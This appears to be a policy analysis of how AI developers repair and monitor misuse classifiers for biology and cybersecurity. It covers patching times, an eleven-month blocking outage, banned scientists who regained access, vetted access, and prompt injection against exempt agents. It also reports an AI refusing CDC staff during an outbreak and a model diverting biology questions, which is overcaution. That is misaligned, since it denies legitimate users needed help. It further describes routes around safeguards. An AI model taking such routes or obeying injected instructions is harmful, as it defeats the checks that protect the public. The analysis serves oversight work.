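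Records of actual misuse have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers eight months of operations that the company disrupted in seven areas, including biological misuse. The company says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. All but one of the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

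That pattern could mean the stronger safeguards on the newest models discourage misuse. It could also arise because those models were available for only part of the period, or because successful misuse of them is harder to notice. The cases are useful evidence of what some attackers try, but they cannot show how many attackers got through undetected.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Davies has described his AISI team's work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the team found and reported a number of attacks and worked with the company to fix them. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixes bypasses that a government tester reports to it, but Davies's account does not include how long the fixes took.

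Outside this work, most of the public material covers rules and design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. It also says that some companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons, citing the document OpenAI published with GPT-5. A framework can require adequate safeguards without showing how quickly a company restores them after a failure. Test results, such as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, don't show this either.

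Reporting on Anthropic's disclosures in August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If that is right, the position on patching times is as follows:

- Anthropic has published an expected range and an admission that repairs took longer than it had hoped, but no time for any individual bypass of its live classifiers.
- OpenAI has worked with AISI on repairs, but has no comparable public record of how long they take.
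- Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have no comparable public record either.

Any of the other four companies might repair bypasses faster than Anthropic, but their silence leaves customers and governments no way to check. It also means that comparisons between companies can mislead, since Anthropic looks worse than a silent rival because it admitted to a problem. Unless governments or customers ask every developer for the same figures, each company has a reason to publish as little as possible.

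The choice of summary figure would matter too. Suppose a developer fixes nine bypasses in 2 days each and needs 90 days for the tenth. The median repair time is 2 days and the mean is 10.8 days. A patient attacker is interested in the tenth bypass, which neither average reveals. A developer would also have to publish the longest repair time and the number of bypasses still open.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

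A developer can withdraw a model instead of patching its weak safeguard. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and later restored it for users worldwide. Withdrawal immediately stops misuse through every bypass on that model, including any the developer has not discovered, but it is also the most disruptive response because every legitimate user loses access.

When the model returned, Anthropic described how its cybersecurity classifiers work. The classifiers sort requests into four categories, and the description explains how the company can make a classifier stricter without knowing the details of a bypass. It doesn't cover why the model was withdrawn or what changed while it was unavailable. Anthropic discussed the redeployment in a separate post.

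| Category | Typical example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a client's system | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging and routine maintenance | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

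Most of the safety margin consists of blocked requests from the low-risk category. When the margin is wide, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker has to make a dangerous request look safe, not just ambiguous. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its previous models. It says it launched the classifiers with the model, so the wide margin may have been in place before the withdrawal.

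A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier gives harmless requests in some field an average score of 0 and disguised harmful ones an average of 2, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier blocks everything above 1.5, it misses about 31 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks 7 per cent of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 roughly halves the share of harmful requests missed, to 16 per cent, but more than doubles the share of harmless requests blocked, also to 16 per cent.

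Changing a threshold requires no retraining, so a developer could widen the margin within hours of a report and narrow it again once it has a proper fix. This would be most useful when the fix takes weeks of redesign. It would not stop a bypass that makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent, because the request would score below any practical threshold. A wide margin is easier to justify in biology than in software security, because biology has no equivalent of finding and repairing a software flaw, but the harmless research it blocks may include work on vaccines and treatments.

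## Known cases in which the classifiers were switched off, evaded or got in the way

Patching a classifier helps only where the classifier is running. The longest failure Anthropic has disclosed was an outage, not a bypass. Most of the scientists whose accounts the company banned in 2026 did not need a universal bypass either, because they used weaker models or asked for help that the classifiers allow. These case reports can show that something happened and sometimes why, but not how common it is.

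### Eleven months without blocking

Anthropic uses outside vendors whose staff talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025, when the company first deployed its biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms they used. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

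A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors had vetted these workers themselves. Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one, for example as a red-teamer.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the same document, reports how Anthropic found the gap. The gap ended in the same month that an outside tip alerted the company to contractors using models outside their assigned work. One investigation may have led to the other, but this is a guess.

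Without logs, Anthropic had to search the conversations directly. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, although ai.rud.is specifies that the search covered retained transcripts. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had both harmless and dangerous uses.

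This is decent evidence against open, careless misuse. It is weaker evidence against someone who had taken a red-teaming job as cover, because that person's transcripts would be among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. If a random sample of 30 contains no bad transcripts, the whole group could still contain as many as 34, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

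Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning holds only if an attacker needs weeks of help. thezvi disputes that premise, arguing that someone held up by one or two particular obstacles could gain a lot from a single exchange. Typical conversation length is also the wrong measure, because a contractor who logged in every day could have returned to a subject many times. Anthropic did raise its rating of the February risk from very low to low, which seems right given how little anyone could have known at the time.

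### What the gap means for a record of patching times

Time to patch is counted from when the developer learns of a problem, so it leaves out any time the problem went undetected. A long outage can therefore lower a developer's average if it is repaired quickly once found. Suppose a developer learns of ten bypasses as soon as each appears and fixes each in 5 days. It then discovers an outage that has lasted 335 days and repairs it in one day. Its average repair time falls from 5 days to 4.6, while its total exposure rises from 50 days to 386.

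The outage is also large compared with Anthropic's estimate for public bypasses. At the lower end of that estimate, a new bypass appears every 47 days and stays live for five days, so a system would need almost nine years to accumulate 335 exposed days.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Anybody can find a public bypass by searching for it, but only the contractors had access to this gap, and nobody had announced it. An attacker would have had to get hired and then notice that the model answered questions it should have blocked. The estimate also covered only bypasses, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for outages.

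Better monitoring could have caught the gap within days. In Anthropic's December 2025 trial on ordinary traffic, the newest classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. At that rate, the feedback platforms would have produced

133,000,000 × 0.0005 / 335 ≈ 200 flags a day

Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary ones, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. It would not be zero, so a simple alarm for platforms that report no flags would have gone off on the first day. Another safeguard is to test every route daily with a few prompts that the classifier should block. Anthropic already does something similar on the cloud platforms that sell Claude. Both checks require a complete list of routes to the model, but Anthropic's assessment left out the feedback platforms.

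thezvi is troubled by how long such mistakes often last and the scale they reach, as well as by the mistakes themselves. He also suspects that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have gone around them rather than found a bypass. The contractors with unauthorised access fit that description, since for about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifier. For an attacker who can find such a route, the skill and hours that red-teamers need to defeat a working classifier are irrelevant.

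### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases of biological research. All five involved trained scientists who concealed their locations, and some also obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

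It may be impossible to establish intent in such cases, even if the scientists cooperate fully. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic also argues that people who openly state malicious aims are usually unsophisticated, so a search for threatening language would miss the people who most worry the company.

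| Subject | How long it went on | What the classifiers did | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Not given before the first block; the operator was back within days of a ban | Blocked every exchange linked to the original request | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning |
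| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | About an hour | Allowed it | A complete draft of a grant application |
| Venoms | Not given | Largely allowed it, by design | A research database and design software |
| Toxins | Not given, but long enough for quarterly reports | Largely allowed it, by design | Computational research and the reports |

The classifiers allowed the orthopoxvirus application and most of the venom and toxin work. They exist mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds or on research with an obvious medical use. Headlines simplified this. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is accurate about the accounts, which the company banned, but not about most of the work the classifiers saw.

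The bird flu case is some evidence that the classifiers work. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards, and Anthropic attributes this to the blocks on its better models. Anthropic judges that these two models helped much less than a stronger one would have, which supports its view that its older models add little risk. However, nobody outside the company can read the messages to check that judgement.

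The orthopoxvirus case is harder to reconcile with the argument for fast patching. One customer of a shared account had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans, in about an hour. A grant application is far from a weapon, and this research aimed to weaken a virus. Still, an expert can get substantial work out of a single session, and a patch that takes days would come too late to interrupt it.

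### Bans that did not last

Anthropic does not give the full time from first use to detection for any of the five cases. The closest figure is the several weeks in the bird flu case. For the chikungunya case it reports something more useful, which is how long its fix lasted. In May 2026 it banned every account it could link to a service through which dozens of life scientists reached Claude, and worked with partners to shut down the service's connections. The operator regained access within days. Requests that Claude would have refused now went to other companies' models, and the virus research continued. Claude also wrote much of the service's software, and there is little reason for a biology classifier to block that kind of coding.

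A ban is a kind of patch, so the same formula applies to it. If a developer takes three weeks to detect an operator who then needs three days to return, the operator has access for

21 / (21 + 3) = 88 per cent

of the time. Cutting detection to three days would reduce that to 50 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that faster detection has limited value while new accounts are so easy to get.

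Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from a region it does not serve, not for their research. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might still have an account. The five cases therefore overrepresent people who broke a rule about location, which is much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose.

These cases are a poor sample in other ways. Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, found all of them itself, and could see only activity on Claude. None involved a novice seeking a known weapon, and we can't tell from these cases whether such novices are absent, blocked or undetected.

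In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes these as efforts with potentially concerning activity. Anthropic describes them more mildly, calling most of them ordinary civilian science and only some of them notable for their possible dual use.

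Searches like this need stored conversations. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a series of requests can reveal a weapons project even when each one looks harmless. Customers who now pay for no retention would lose some privacy. The September cases are a fairly strong argument for the change, and they cast some doubt on Anthropic's decision in February to give offline monitoring a lower priority. Blocking alerted the company to the chikungunya work, but it could not have exposed projects that the classifiers allowed.

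In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an account of ChatGPT users who had asked about biological weapons. Unlike Cisco's test, in which researchers asked the questions, these cases show what members of the public want to know. A question alone shows only interest, which could come from curiosity, research for fiction or fear. To judge the classifier, one would also need to know whether it blocked the answer, how complete any answer was, and how soon OpenAI noticed.

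### When the classifier blocks the wrong people

Classifiers also fail by blocking legitimate work, which can do serious harm in an emergency. An AI system reportedly refused to help staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the United States public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus. It is unclear from this one case how often such refusals happen, or whether this one delayed the response. They are hard to avoid because people fighting an outbreak ask many of the same questions as someone who wants to start one.

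The best-documented example is the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the system diverted questions in areas such as biology and chemistry to an older model, which HLTH (2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.8. The timing was unfortunate because Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 partly for its ability in drug discovery.

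Anthropic defends the decision by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would have made users in every other field wait too. The August retraining helped patients, students and clinicians most. Questions about laboratory results or symptoms now usually get through, but Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology or drug development.

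Some of this harm is unavoidable if a classifier judges only the content. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier strict enough to stop the venom project in the September report would probably have stopped the early work on captopril too.

### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic's answer is vetted access, also called trusted access, which takes account of who is asking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes.

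When Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026, HLTH reported that access was limited to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's software security programme, and selected biology researchers. Anthropic later introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved professionals several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to the same programme and describes the current users as vetted organisations.

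Access to the strongest models is still narrow. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* sets out a separate plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories, in which the head of a laboratory must pass verification before adding other researchers. The plan gives researchers in biology or chemistry access only to Opus-class models. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the United States government for Mythos-class models, and the first participants have enrolled in it.

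This would suit an agency like the CDC, because its identity is easy to confirm and its need is obvious. But public health bodies would have to enrol before an outbreak, because there is no time to apply during one. A small, little-known laboratory would find it harder to make its case, even if its work is harmless.

Vetting alone would not have resolved the September cases. The scientists held real research posts, and the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a check of qualifications might have approved several of them. Anthropic excluded them because of where they were, and military or state links increased its concern about some of them. A vetting programme therefore has to judge institutions and governments as well as people, a political task for which an AI company is not obviously equipped.

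The eleven-month gap in effect gave 50,000 people an unplanned exemption, five times the number at the largest company that Anthropic had deliberately exempted by February. They had passed only poor checks, and the logging was off. Vetted users need better screening and a working record of their conversations, because the classifier blocks less for them.

An outsider might also try to use an approved customer's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Instructions hidden in a web page or document can sometimes redirect an agent, which is known as prompt injection. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way, because people already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for free computing, and no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This argument is sensible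 but incomplete, because stealing computing power is profitable only at scale, while someone with one hard biology question might need to hijack an exempt agent only once.
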